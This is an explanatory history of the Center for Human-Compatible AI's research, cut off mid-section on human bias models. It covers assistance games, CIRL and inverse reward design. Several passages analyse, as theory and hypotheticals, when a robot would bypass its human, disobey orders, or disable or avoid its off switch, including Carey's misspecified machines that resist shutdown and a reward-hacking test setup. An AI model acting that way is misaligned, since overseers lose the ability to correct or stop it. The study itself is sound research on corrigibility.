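# The Center for Human-Compatible AI's turn from formal models to deep learning experiments

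## CHAI's founding aim and the concepts behind it

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies how people can keep control of artificial intelligence as it grows more capable. Berkeley launched the center in August 2016 (CHAI, *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, 2016), with branches at Cornell University and the University of Michigan. Its director is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, one of the most widely used textbooks in the field. CHAI's stated goal is to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems".

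The word "provably" implies a mathematical argument from stated assumptions. The center's early papers offered such arguments about idealised machines that are uncertain of what people want. From about 2019, several CHAI researchers also ran experiments, training neural networks in simulated sports and video games and measuring how the resulting agents behaved.

Little in CHAI's founding plans suggested a later turn to deep learning experiments. The LA Times, in *Could artificial intelligence help humanity?* (2016), reported that the center would study how to build human values into AI and would create a mathematical framework. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that recommended a launch grant of $5,555,550 over five years, listed four likely research topics, all about human values: how a machine might infer them from text and video, how to handle half-defined terms such as "health", how human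 inconsistency affects them, and how to trade off one person's values against another's. The foundation estimated a 50 percent chance that within two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation among the foundation's technical advisers. By September 2020, CHAI had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty and around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, according to *Progress Report 2020* (Russell, 2020).

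### The standard model and its replacement

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". A designer writes down an objective, such as winning at chess or reaching the airport, and the machine treats that objective as complete and correct and computes the actions that best achieve it. In an interview that the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported in *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said the approach worked well in laboratories, where a robot could do little more than drive around the building and its designers could foresee most of the consequences. His complaint is about what happens when the machine works in the wider world and can take many more actions. He calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and whose food and family then turned to gold too.

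CHAI's usual example is the software that selects posts and videos on social media. Suppose its fixed objective is "engagement", counted in clicks and minutes. The software tries out selections, keeps the ones that raise the count and drops the rest. If more extreme material holds people's attention longer, users will see more of it, even though no programmer asked for that and the code contains no bug. This happens because the count leaves out most of what users and everyone else care about. Russell claims that such systems have in fact caused a shift towards extremes, but he cites no measurement, and the size of the effect is an empirical question. The case against the standard model requires only that the count can diverge from people's real interests, and that a more capable optimiser may then widen the gap.

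The replacement rests on three principles:

1. The machine's objective is to help people realise the future they prefer.
2. The machine is explicitly uncertain about what that future is.
3. Human behaviour is evidence of it.

Under these principles, a machine treats the minutes a person spends on a video as only one clue to what that person wants. Complaining and deleting the app are others, and the machine keeps collecting such clues while it is in use. Russell said much the same about robots at the launch. In a statement quoted in Popular Science's *UC Berkeley Is Investigating How To Design Robots That Can Learn Human Values*, he said that having designers specify the values "would probably be a disaster" and that robots should instead observe people and learn from them.

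Russell describes the new model as strictly more general than the standard model, which is the special case where the machine has no uncertainty. He also claims that machines built on the three principles act cautiously, defer to people, let people switch them off and, "under some conditions", are provably beneficial. The proofs concern a formal version of the idea, the assistance game, in which a human and a machine share one payoff but only the human knows what it is. The claim of provable benefit depends heavily on the conditions. The first version of the model, for instance, assumes that people's preferences are stable, and Russell notes that a machine designed on that assumption might freely modify what people want.

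### The basic concepts, in one example

The example of a hospital cart introduces the vocabulary that the theorems and the experiments share. The cart carries clean linen from the laundry to a ward along one of two corridors. The short corridor takes 2 minutes, or 12 if somebody has parked a bed in it. The long one always takes 5. The engineers award 10 points for a delivery and subtract 1 for every minute.

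| | Short corridor | Long corridor |
|---|---|---|
| No bed in the short corridor | 8 points | 5 points |
| Bed in the short corridor | −2 points | 5 points |

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes a problem like this one mathematically. Its main parts are a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a *reward*, which is a number attached to each step. (Many versions add a discount, so that later rewards count for less.) "Markov" refers to the assumption that, once the current state is known, earlier history makes no difference to what comes next. For the cart, the state is its position and whether a bed is present, and the actions are the two corridors. Suppose each new trip begins with a bed in the short corridor with probability 0.2, whatever happened on the trip before.

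A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. Solving an MDP means finding a policy with the highest expected total reward. If a screen in the laundry shows the short corridor, the best policy is to take that corridor when it is clear and the long one when it is not, which earns an average of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4 points a trip. In problems with many steps, a computer can find the best policy by working backwards, because the value of a state equals the immediate reward of the best action plus the expected value of the state that follows.

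Without the screen, the cart can no longer see the full state, and the problem becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). The agent has to act on a belief, meaning a probability for each state it might be in. If the probability of a bed is *p*, the short corridor is worth 8 − 10*p* points on average and the long one 5, so the short corridor is better whenever *p* is below 0.3. At 0.2, the cart should take the short corridor and expect 6 points. If a microphone picks up a rattle on 60 percent of trips when a bed is there and on 10 percent when it is not, then a rattle raises the probability of a bed from 0.2 to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.08) = 0.6, and the cart should take the long corridor instead.

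This part of the model matters most for CHAI's founding idea. A hidden preference, such as which of two wards the nurse wants the linen in, takes the place of the hidden bed, and something the nurse does takes the place of the rattle. The machine is then uncertain about its objective in the same way that the cart is uncertain about the corridor.

An engineer can write out the policy for two corridors as a table, but no table could list every possible picture from a camera. A *neural network policy* replaces the table with a large adjustable formula that takes in pixels and outputs a probability for each action. The output depends on many thousands or millions of numbers called weights. *Deep reinforcement learning* (deep RL) sets those weights by trial and error. The cart makes a trip, the computer adds up the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward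 become more likely. After many trips, usually in simulation, the policy may be very good, though nobody has written down why.

*Behaviour cloning* needs no reward. A porter steers the cart for a few weeks while a computer records every picture and every turn of the wheel, and the engineers train a network to predict the porter's action from the picture. The network learns the porter's bad habits as well as the good ones. It also has no examples of situations the porter never got into, such as a cart wedged sideways in a lift door.

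The remaining terms require a second agent. Suppose two carts meet head-on in a narrow corridor, and each can keep to its own left or its own right. They pass if both make the same choice and collide if they do not. In *self-play*, an agent trains with or against copies of itself, so both carts would run the same developing policy. An *equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own policy. Both carts keeping right is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping left. Self-play may settle on either, and the training gives the carts no information about which side the hospital's porters use.

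In games where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees a player a minimum average result, whatever the opponent does. If a prankster blocks one of two equally long corridors before the cart sets out, a cart that picks its corridor by tossing a fair coin still gets through on half its trips on average. A cart that always turns right gets through every time until the prankster notices, and never after that. Researchers often use self-play to search for an equilibrium in such games, but a network may not have reached one even after training for a long time and beating all its earlier versions.

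Reinforcement learning, including deep RL, ordinarily belongs to the standard model. The engineers chose the 10 points and the 1-point penalty, and training treats both as fixed. The score doesn't change if the cart wakes patients by racing past their doors at night. Russell lists MDPs, POMDPs and reinforcement learning among the standard model's tools and says that researchers need to rebuild them to allow for uncertain objectives. So when CHAI's researchers took up deep RL, they were often working with methods that the center hoped to replace.

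### Guarantees and measured results

The statement "If the chance of a bed is below 0.3, a cart that cannot see the corridor should take the short one" is a *guarantee*, meaning that it has been proved for every case that meets its stated assumptions. One line of algebra proves it for every value of *p* below 0.3, without any trial runs. One of the assumptions is that a blocked trip takes 12 minutes. If it really takes 30 minutes, the short corridor earns only 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × (−20) = 2.4 points on average when *p* is 0.2, less than half of what the long corridor would have earned. The algebra is still correct, but the trip time it assumes is wrong for this hospital. An error like this in the model a machine reasons with is called *misspecification*, and no proof carried out inside the model will reveal it.

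A *measured result* covers the cases somebody tried. If engineers train a network policy and the cart then makes 1,000 trips without a failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent, provided that the trips are independent and future trips are of the same kind. This is good evidence, and much of the method's appeal is that engineers can gather it without understanding the network. But it also assumes that the future will resemble the test. A new wing with glass doors would make that assumption false. Researchers call such a difference between training and use *distribution shift*. The prankster is a more serious problem, because he deliberately looks for a trip on which the cart fails.

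CHAI's leadership has kept to the stricter of the two standards. In *CHAI Progress Report May 2022*, Russell (2023) writes that developers must be able to prove that a system will perform properly in many kinds of situation, including unexpected ones, and that merely appearing to work is not enough. He identifies an obstacle to such proofs in deep learning, since a trained deep network performs its task according to unknown principles. A proof has to start from something known about the system. For the cart with the table, it can start from the table, but for the cart with the network it has to start from a long list of weights, from which it is hard to derive what the cart will do in front of a glass door.

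In September 2026 he argued, in an interview reported in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, that developers should have to demonstrate the necessary safety properties before they release a system, as the makers of aeroplanes and medicines do. Medicines reach patients largely because of measured results from clinical trials, so his public demands may require less than proof. The center now has room for both formal and experimental work. The call for posters in CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) lists provably beneficial AI, assistance games and formal verification alongside the safety of large language models.

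The rest of this history examines what happens to guarantees when researchers who began by proving theorems turn to experiments. Some of the early theorems may still apply to a trained agent, if it meets their assumptions, but others may not. A trained agent can also fail in ways that nobody anticipated when writing the assumptions, and only an experiment would reveal those failures.

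## The theorems on assistance and deference, 2016 to 2018

CHAI's early theory comes mostly from four papers written in 2016 and 2017 by different combinations of Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Smitha Milli, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell. The papers define the assistance game and use it, or similar models, to determine when a machine has reason not to disable its off switch, when it should follow an order, and how far it should trust a reward function that a person wrote.

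### The game and the belief update

The starting point was *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), a family of methods for observing someone's behaviour and inferring which reward function it maximises. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016) identified two flaws in using IRL directly to give machines the right goals. A robot that watches a person make coffee every morning might acquire the goal of getting coffee for itself, when the person only wanted help making it. IRL also assumes that the person acts as efficiently as she would if the robot weren't there, so it doesn't account for her slowing down to explain a step or showing the robot where she keeps the spare coffee.

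Their remedy was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the original form of the assistance game. A CIRL game has these parts:

- *S*, a set of world states.
- *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ, the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- *T*, the next-state rule of an MDP, except that it depends on both players' actions.
- Θ, a set of possible preferences. One of them, θ, is the human's actual preference. It never changes, and only the human observes it.
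- *R*, a reward that depends on the state, both actions and θ. Both players receive it.
- *P*₀, a prior probability for each combination of starting state and θ, which both players know.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1.

At each step, both players see the current state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. Each player follows a policy, and the best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total reward. Because the reward is shared, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although neither teaching nor learning is part of the game's definition.

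The robot learns about θ from what the human does. By Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability that a person with preference θ would take this action

The last factor is the human model, the machine's assumption about how people act given what they want. If that assumption is wrong, the calculation still produces a belief, and the machine may be confident in it even though it is false.

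Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the update with a game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts out treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human moves first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. Suppose the robot expects her to make two staples when θ is below ⅓, one of each when it is between ⅓ and ⅔, and two paperclips otherwise. If she makes two staples, the robot rules out every θ above ⅓, and its belief becomes uniform between 0 and ⅓, with a mean of ⅙. The paper proves that when the robot has nothing more to learn, as here, it does best by acting as though θ were equal to its mean. It therefore makes 90 staples, which are worth 90 × ⅚ = 75 on average, while 50 of each are worth only 50.

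### From two players to one

Problems in which several agents each hold private information are usually much harder than POMDPs. In the worst case, the computing time of general methods grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. CIRL avoids this worst case because the only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start.

The proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees everything that both players can see, but does not see θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule of the form "if your preference is this, do that". The coordinator therefore faces an ordinary POMDP. Its hidden state is the world state together with θ, so it has |*S*| × |Θ| states, and for every pair of policies in the original game there is a coordinator policy that earns the same reward. It follows that some optimal pair depends only on the current state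 and the robot's belief about θ, not on the rest of the game's history, although the human's policy also depends on θ itself. The number of rules the coordinator must choose from is still exponential in the size of Θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later reduced this number by an exponential factor.

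The theorem describes the best the two players could do if they agreed on a joint plan before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan. A robot that carries out its half of an optimal plan may do badly with a person who doesn't know the other half, and the theorem gives no bound on how badly.

### Why expert demonstrations can be poor teaching

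The same paper proves that a person who demonstrates a task as if she were alone does not, in general, teach as well as she could. Suppose θ is 0.49 in the office-supplies example, so that a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51. Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02, since one of each is worth only 1. A robot that expects her to act this way concludes that θ is between 0 and 0.5, takes the mean of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she values the two items about equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

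In the paper's equilibrium, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). The pair earns an average of about 69.3 over all θ in that equilibrium, compared with 69 when the human acts as if alone. The gain is small in this game, but the theorem is only that games with such a gain exist.

The difference was clearer in a simulation on a grid. In the first half of each run, a simulated human steered a robot around the grid, and in the second half the robot acted on the reward function it had inferred. The "expert" demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. The "instructive" demonstrator also visited other rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly drawn preferences, the robot lost less reward after instructive demonstrations and estimated the reward function more accurately.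 Both players were programs, so the experiment did not test whether people would teach this way.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related limit. In its setting, a person has one of two goals, and every action that is best for the first is also best for the second. If the robot assumes that she acts as though she were alone, it cannot be certain that she has the first goal after seeing one such action, however rational she is, because a person with the second goal might have done the same.

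These results create a problem for designers. A robot can learn from a person's behaviour only if it has a model of how that person acts, but a person who understands the robot has a reason to act differently from what the simplest model predicts.

### The off-switch game

A robot with the fixed goal of fetching coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't fetch anything after somebody has turned it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. Their game consists of a single decision. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is *U*. The human knows *U*, and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can:

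- act at once and bypass the human, which is worth *U*;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or press the off switch.

A rational human allows the action when *U* is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. Waiting therefore yields *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is max(*U*, 0). For every possible *U*, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

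E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. So a robot that maximises the human's expected payoff never loses by waiting. Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to *U* being positive and some to *U* being negative.

Suppose the hospital cart has worked out a new delivery timetable, and it assigns equal probability to every value between −40 and +60 that the timetable could have for the nurses. The value has a 60 percent chance of being positive, with an average of 30, and a 40 percent chance of being negative, with an average of −20. Introducing the timetable at once is worth 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10. If the cart waits, the nurses veto the timetable if its value is negative, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

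Now suppose that the nurses err with probability *e*, so that they approve a good timetable with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*. Waiting is then worth 18(1 − *e*) − 8*e* = 18 − 26*e*. This falls below 10 once *e* exceeds 8/26, or about 31 percent. Above that error rate, a cart that maximizes only the nurses' expected payoff, and is given the value of *e*, will introduce the timetable without asking.

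A constant error rate is a crude model, because people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a *noisily rational* human, who allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β)). With β set to 10, she lets through an action worth −40 about 2 percent of the time and one worth −2 about 45 percent of the time. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

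σ² × (average slope of the human's policy) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The slope measures how quickly her chance of allowing the action rises with its value. In the formula, the robot's uncertainty and her responsiveness to *U* count in favor of leaving the switch working, and the loss the robot would expect if she overruled it at random counts against. If lightning controlled the switch, the slope would be zero and the robot would have no positive reason to leave it working. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows fairly well what it should do and the toddler's choices carry little information.

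The paper shows that making the machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants, in the hope of making it safer, strengthens its incentive to wait but lowers the value it produces. The loss is steeper when the machine has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary patterns of human error, and proves that the machine's choice depends on only five summary statistics. It also criticises the assumptions of a normal distribution and a noisily rational human as typically unrealistic.

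### When a robot should disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a series of decisions, because a single decision cannot show how a robot's behaviour changes as it learns. At each step, the human gives an order and the robot chooses whether to follow it. The paper compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers θ from all the orders so far and takes the action that is best under its estimate.

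If the second robot's models are correct, it never does worse on average than the obedient one, because obeying is always among its options. It does better whenever the human is less than perfectly rational, because it can learn what she usually wants from many orders, even though any one of them may be a mistake. The optimal robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, as it learns more about θ, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for her, and it gains its advantage by disobeying the rest. Less rational humans have more to gain in the end, but the robot needs longer to learn from their noisier orders.

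In Russell's 2020 progress report, CHAI concluded that commercial pressure for efficiency will tend to produce systems that sometimes ignore their users, because a system that follows every instruction gives up some performance.

The paper's advice to designers is more cautious than its theorems, because Milli and colleagues also simulated robots whose models were wrong. The robot chose among ten actions, and the human's preferences depended on ten features of each action. A robot whose model lacked some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient one. The paper therefore recommends leaning towards a model with more features.

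They also propose a test for missing features, using a robot that acts on the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the value of θ that makes the orders received so far most probable. They prove that if the size of θ is limited, such a robot follows the human's first order whenever some allowed θ would make that order the best choice. Frequent disagreement with first orders is therefore a sign that the robot's model lacks something the human cares about. In the simulation, the robot obeyed for ten orders, calculated how often its estimate would have led it to follow a first order, and kept obeying if the rate was low. It did better than the same robot without the test when features were missing, and no worse when the model was complete. Unlike the theoretically optimal robot, the maximum likelihood robot also acts the same way even if it makes a wrong assumption about how noisy the human is.

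### The written reward as evidence

People also instruct machines by writing reward functions, which the standard model treats as final. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward function as evidence about what its designer wants, and assumes the designer wrote it with particular situations in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps of grass and dirt, and it does not mention lava because the maps have none.

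The reward in this model is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares on a route. Call the true weights *w* and the weights that Alice writes *v*. Let *f*(*v*) be the average feature counts of the robot's routes when it optimises *v* in the training environment. The main assumption is that Alice is more likely to write a given *v* if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true weights in that environment:

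P(*v* | *w*) ∝ exp(β *w*·*f*(*v*))

Here a larger β means a better designer (in the off-switch formula a larger β meant a less rational human). Bayes' rule turns the assumption around:

P(*w* | *v*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w*·*f*(*v*)) / *Z*(*w*)

*Z*(*w*) is the sum of exp(β *w*·*f*(*u*)) over every reward function *u* that Alice could have written. It corrects for true weights that would make almost any written reward look good.

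The robot should be suspicious of lava because the training maps contain none. The lava count in *f* is therefore zero for every reward function Alice could have written. This means the weight on lava affects neither the formula's numerator nor *Z*(*w*), so the robot's belief about that weight stays at its prior. If Alice gave lava a weight of zero, the robot learns nothing from that zero. It does learn a good deal about the weights on grass and dirt, because the training maps contain both.

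Uncertainty alone does not make the robot cautious. If the prior for the lava weight is symmetric around zero, its average is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward will cross the lava whenever that shortens the trip. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot draw a sample of weights from its belief and plan using the lowest reward that any of them assigns at each step. The off-switch theorem did not need this worst-case planning, because a better-informed human could decide. Worst-case planning also requires a reference point, since rewards have meaning only relative to one another. After comparing several, the researchers chose the average feature counts from training.

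They tested the method in "Lavaland", a set of small grid maps. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. Another version imitated *reward hacking*, where a machine collects reward through a loophole. Two sensors gave matching readings of the terrain in training, but in the test lava had the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. The more realistic versions gave the robot 50 raw numbers for each square and no indicator for lava. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava.

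The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. A robot that took the written reward literally entered lava more often than one that used inverse reward design, both with terrain indicators and with a reward fitted directly to the raw numbers. All the methods did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target and then wrote a reward for the labels. The classifier had no label for lava and sometimes labeled it as a target.

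The evidence for inverse reward design is mainly experimental. The paper's one formal proposition is that adding a constant to the features does not change the robot's belief, and no theorem shows that the robot will avoid lava. The robot's caution is also a drawback when something unfamiliar is good, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be the better remedy. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still assumed that the designer does nearly as well as possible in the training environment, but it allowed the true reward to come from a different set than the rewards the designer could write.

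### What the results assume

| Result | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| A CIRL game reduces to a POMDP | The human knows θ, and θ never changes. Both players know the prior and see the state and each other's actions. They can agree on a joint plan in advance. |
| Acting as if alone is not always the best teaching | The human demonstrates first and the robot then works alone. The robot responds optimally to the demonstrations it expects. The result holds for some games, not all. |
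| A robot never loses by waiting at the off switch | The human knows *U* and always chooses correctly. The robot's belief matches the true probabilities. Waiting costs nothing, and the human's choice is the robot's only further source of information. |
| The formula for a fallible human | The robot's belief is a normal distribution. The robot knows how the human's choices depend on *U*. |
| An inferring robot does at least as well as an obedient one | The reward is a weighted sum of features that the robot knows. Each step is independent of the last. The robot has the right prior and the right human model. |
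| Inverse reward design avoids unfamiliar terrain (experimental result) | The prior includes a good approximation to the true reward, which is a weighted sum of features. The robot knows the training environment, and the designer did nearly as well as possible there. |

Several of these assumptions require the human to be unusually well informed. The off-switch result, for instance, depends on the human knowing the value of the proposed action, and later theorems show that deference can fail when the human and the machine each see only part of the situation. But the main objections at the time concerned the machine's beliefs.

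### The machine that has finished learning

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, raised an objection known as the problem of *fully updated deference*. In the off-switch game, the robot waits because it can learn something about *U* from the human's decision. The off switch itself has no value to the robot, so if the robot can learn the same thing in another way, such as by watching people for long enough, it may do that instead. Once it has learned all it can, it can learn nothing more from the human's decision, and any chance that she will choose wrongly becomes a reason to bypass her.

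Suppose that after months of observation, the hospital cart estimates that the value of its timetable lies between 0 and 20. Introducing the timetable at once is still worth 10, but waiting is now worth 10(1 − *e*), because the nurses have no bad timetable to veto and can only block a good one. An error rate of 1 percent is now enough to make waiting the worse choice, whereas before it took 31 percent.

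Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already proved that if the robot is certain of the human's preferences, waiting is optimal only when the human is perfectly rational. They also noted an important limitation: the off switch was the robot's only source of information. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, gather the information it needed and then decide. Two later papers repeat the first point. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows her to be irrational. *The Veto Variable* (2026) names two conditions for deference, well-calibrated uncertainty in the machine and a sufficiently rational human, and notes that the result weakens if either condition weakens.

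Defenders of assistance games can reply that a machine serves a person better by preventing her mistake if it knows what she wants and is right about the consequences. A self-driving car, for example, should not hand control to a toddler. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a robot with perfect knowledge of someone's preferences may lack a fact that she has, and may choose an action she knows would be disastrous. An off switch would still be useful in that case, provided that the robot allows for the possibility that she knows something it doesn't.

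This is a good answer when the machine's belief is correct. When the belief is wrong, the machine has the same reason to override the human, and it cannot tell from its own calculation which case it is in. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the dispute between MIRI and CHAI, illustrates this with an AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason to consult people about it, but it has no doubt about the paperclips.

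### Carey's misspecified machines

Carey (2017) gave worked examples of this kind of error in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. MIRI supported his research on *corrigibility*, a system's acceptance of correction and shutdown from its operators. In his examples, the machine learns from human recommendations as usual, but its reward function may contain a programming error that it does not account for.

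In the first game, the machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Since θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But in 10 percent of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the machine calculate the risky action's worth as 2 + 52θ. That is more than 1 whatever θ is, so the machine takes the risky action regardless of what the human recommends. In 5 percent of cases, the sign is wrong and θ is 1, so the human loses 50, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. The other 95 percent of cases can add at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever she does.

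Giving the human a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it. If the programmers hard-code the machine to obey the command, the human can recommend the safe action first and order a shutdown if the machine ignores her. She then earns 1 when the machine works properly and 0 when it doesn't, an average of 0.9. But if the machine can reach its goal by a route where the command is unavailable, a faulty machine will take that route, and the game becomes a losing one again.

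Carey also examined two ways of rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, the machine shuts itself down even when it is working properly, and the human gets nothing. If the reward equals what the machine expected to gain by continuing, it keeps its off switch when avoiding the switch has a small drawback, but avoids it when doing so brings a small benefit.

None of this contradicts the theorems, which assume that the machine's belief about θ is correct. A sign error breaks that assumption. Carey argues that an off switch is supposed to work when everything else has failed, so a guarantee that requires a correct prior and reward function is least useful when people most need it. Milli and colleagues' test for a wrong model does not solve this problem. Carey describes a machine that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one because its programmers gave both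 the same label. It predicts the human's orders perfectly, so it passes the test, and then it repeats the bad action indefinitely.

Carey chose the 10 percent error rate and the loss of 50 himself, so the games show that such failures are possible but not how often they would occur. He proposed a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious mistakes. The machine would need some incentive to keep the module and none to remove it. He thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework.

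CHAI came to accept much of this criticism. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a risk survey that CHAI counts among its own work, cites Carey's finding that a machine may still resist correction if its uncertainty about the reward is badly specified. In the 2020 progress report, Russell and his staff call the off-switch result a "partial solution". They write that a machine with a wrong prior may mistakenly come to believe that it knows human preferences perfectly, and can then resist shutdown. But they credit the paper with making the problem easier to discuss in technical terms, because researchers can now ask which of its assumptions hold.

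## Why deep learning experiments began, 2017 to 2020

The theorems of 2016 and 2017 assume that a computer can find the best policies in a reasonable time, and that the robot knows how a person's actions depend on her preferences. Both assumptions cause problems for anyone building an assistance-game robot. Between 2017 and 2020, work on these problems led several CHAI researchers to neural networks, though they also had other reasons for running experiments.

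### The size of the exact calculation

The coordinator in the CIRL proof gives the human a rule that assigns an action to each preference she might have. If she has 5 actions and 10 possible preferences, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 such rules. If the robot also has 5 actions, the coordinator must choose among 48,828,125 combinations of a rule and a robot action at every step. With 20 possible preferences, there would be about 95 trillion rules.

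Malik and colleagues (2018) found a way to avoid listing the rules. Suppose the robot has a fixed plan, which specifies what it will do now and how it will respond to each thing the human might do. A human who knows this plan and her own preference only has to compare her 5 actions. The planner can therefore work out her best action separately for each preference:

max over rules *d* of Σ *b*(θ) *Q*(θ, *d*(θ)) = Σ *b*(θ) max over actions *a* of *Q*(θ, *a*)

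Here *b*(θ) is the robot's belief in θ, and *Q*(θ, *a*) is the total reward if the human's preference is θ, she takes action *a* and the robot follows its plan. Computing the left side requires a search over 9,765,625 rules, while the right side gives the same answer from only 10 × 5 = 50 values of *Q*. The method also works when the human is not perfectly rational, because the planner can replace the maximum with another formula for how she chooses. Malik and colleagues tried it on a cooking problem in which the human knows the recipe and the robot must infer it from her actions.

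This saving applies only to the human's choices. The robot's plan needs a continuation for each of her 5 actions. If the robot also has 5 actions and there are *N* plans for the remaining steps, there are 5 × *N*⁵ plans that begin one step earlier. That gives 5 plans for the last step, 15,625 for the last two and about 5 × 10²¹ for the last three. POMDP software can discard or skip most of these plans, but an exact solution still requires listing the possible states and preferences. Nobody can write such a list for a robot that sees through a camera and serves a real person. Researchers later used deep RL to find approximate solutions to much larger assistance games.

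### Learning how people make mistakes

A faster planner helps little if the model of the human is wrong. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that people are either optimal or noisily rational. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. A robot that assumes she is noisily rational can't tell whether she underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later than she did. If it instead assumes she overvalues immediate pleasures, it might conclude that she enjoys writing all night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

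The slides for their conference talk, *On the Feasibility of Learning Human Biases for Reward Inference*, cite another objection to the noisily rational model, which Paul Christiano raised in 2015. He argued that a machine without a model of how a person makes mistakes can't correct for them, so it can do no better than the person does.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that the obvious alternative, learning the human model from data, cannot work with data alone. Their proof treats behaviour as the output of a planner, a procedure that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. Suppose a robot has observed a person's policy and is trying to infer her reward function. One possible planner returns the observed policy whatever reward function it is given. Paired with that planner, every reward function fits the data perfectly, and further observations of the same person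 will not rule any of them out.

Some of these explanations are dangerous. A person who perfectly maximises a reward behaves just like one who perfectly minimises its negative, and a robot that accepted the second explanation would work towards the outcome the person likes least. To choose between them, the robot needs what *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls normative assumptions. Somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake, because behaviour alone can't settle that.

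Shah and colleagues asked how well a learned human model would do with a few such assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the robot knows the person's reward function in some of the tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

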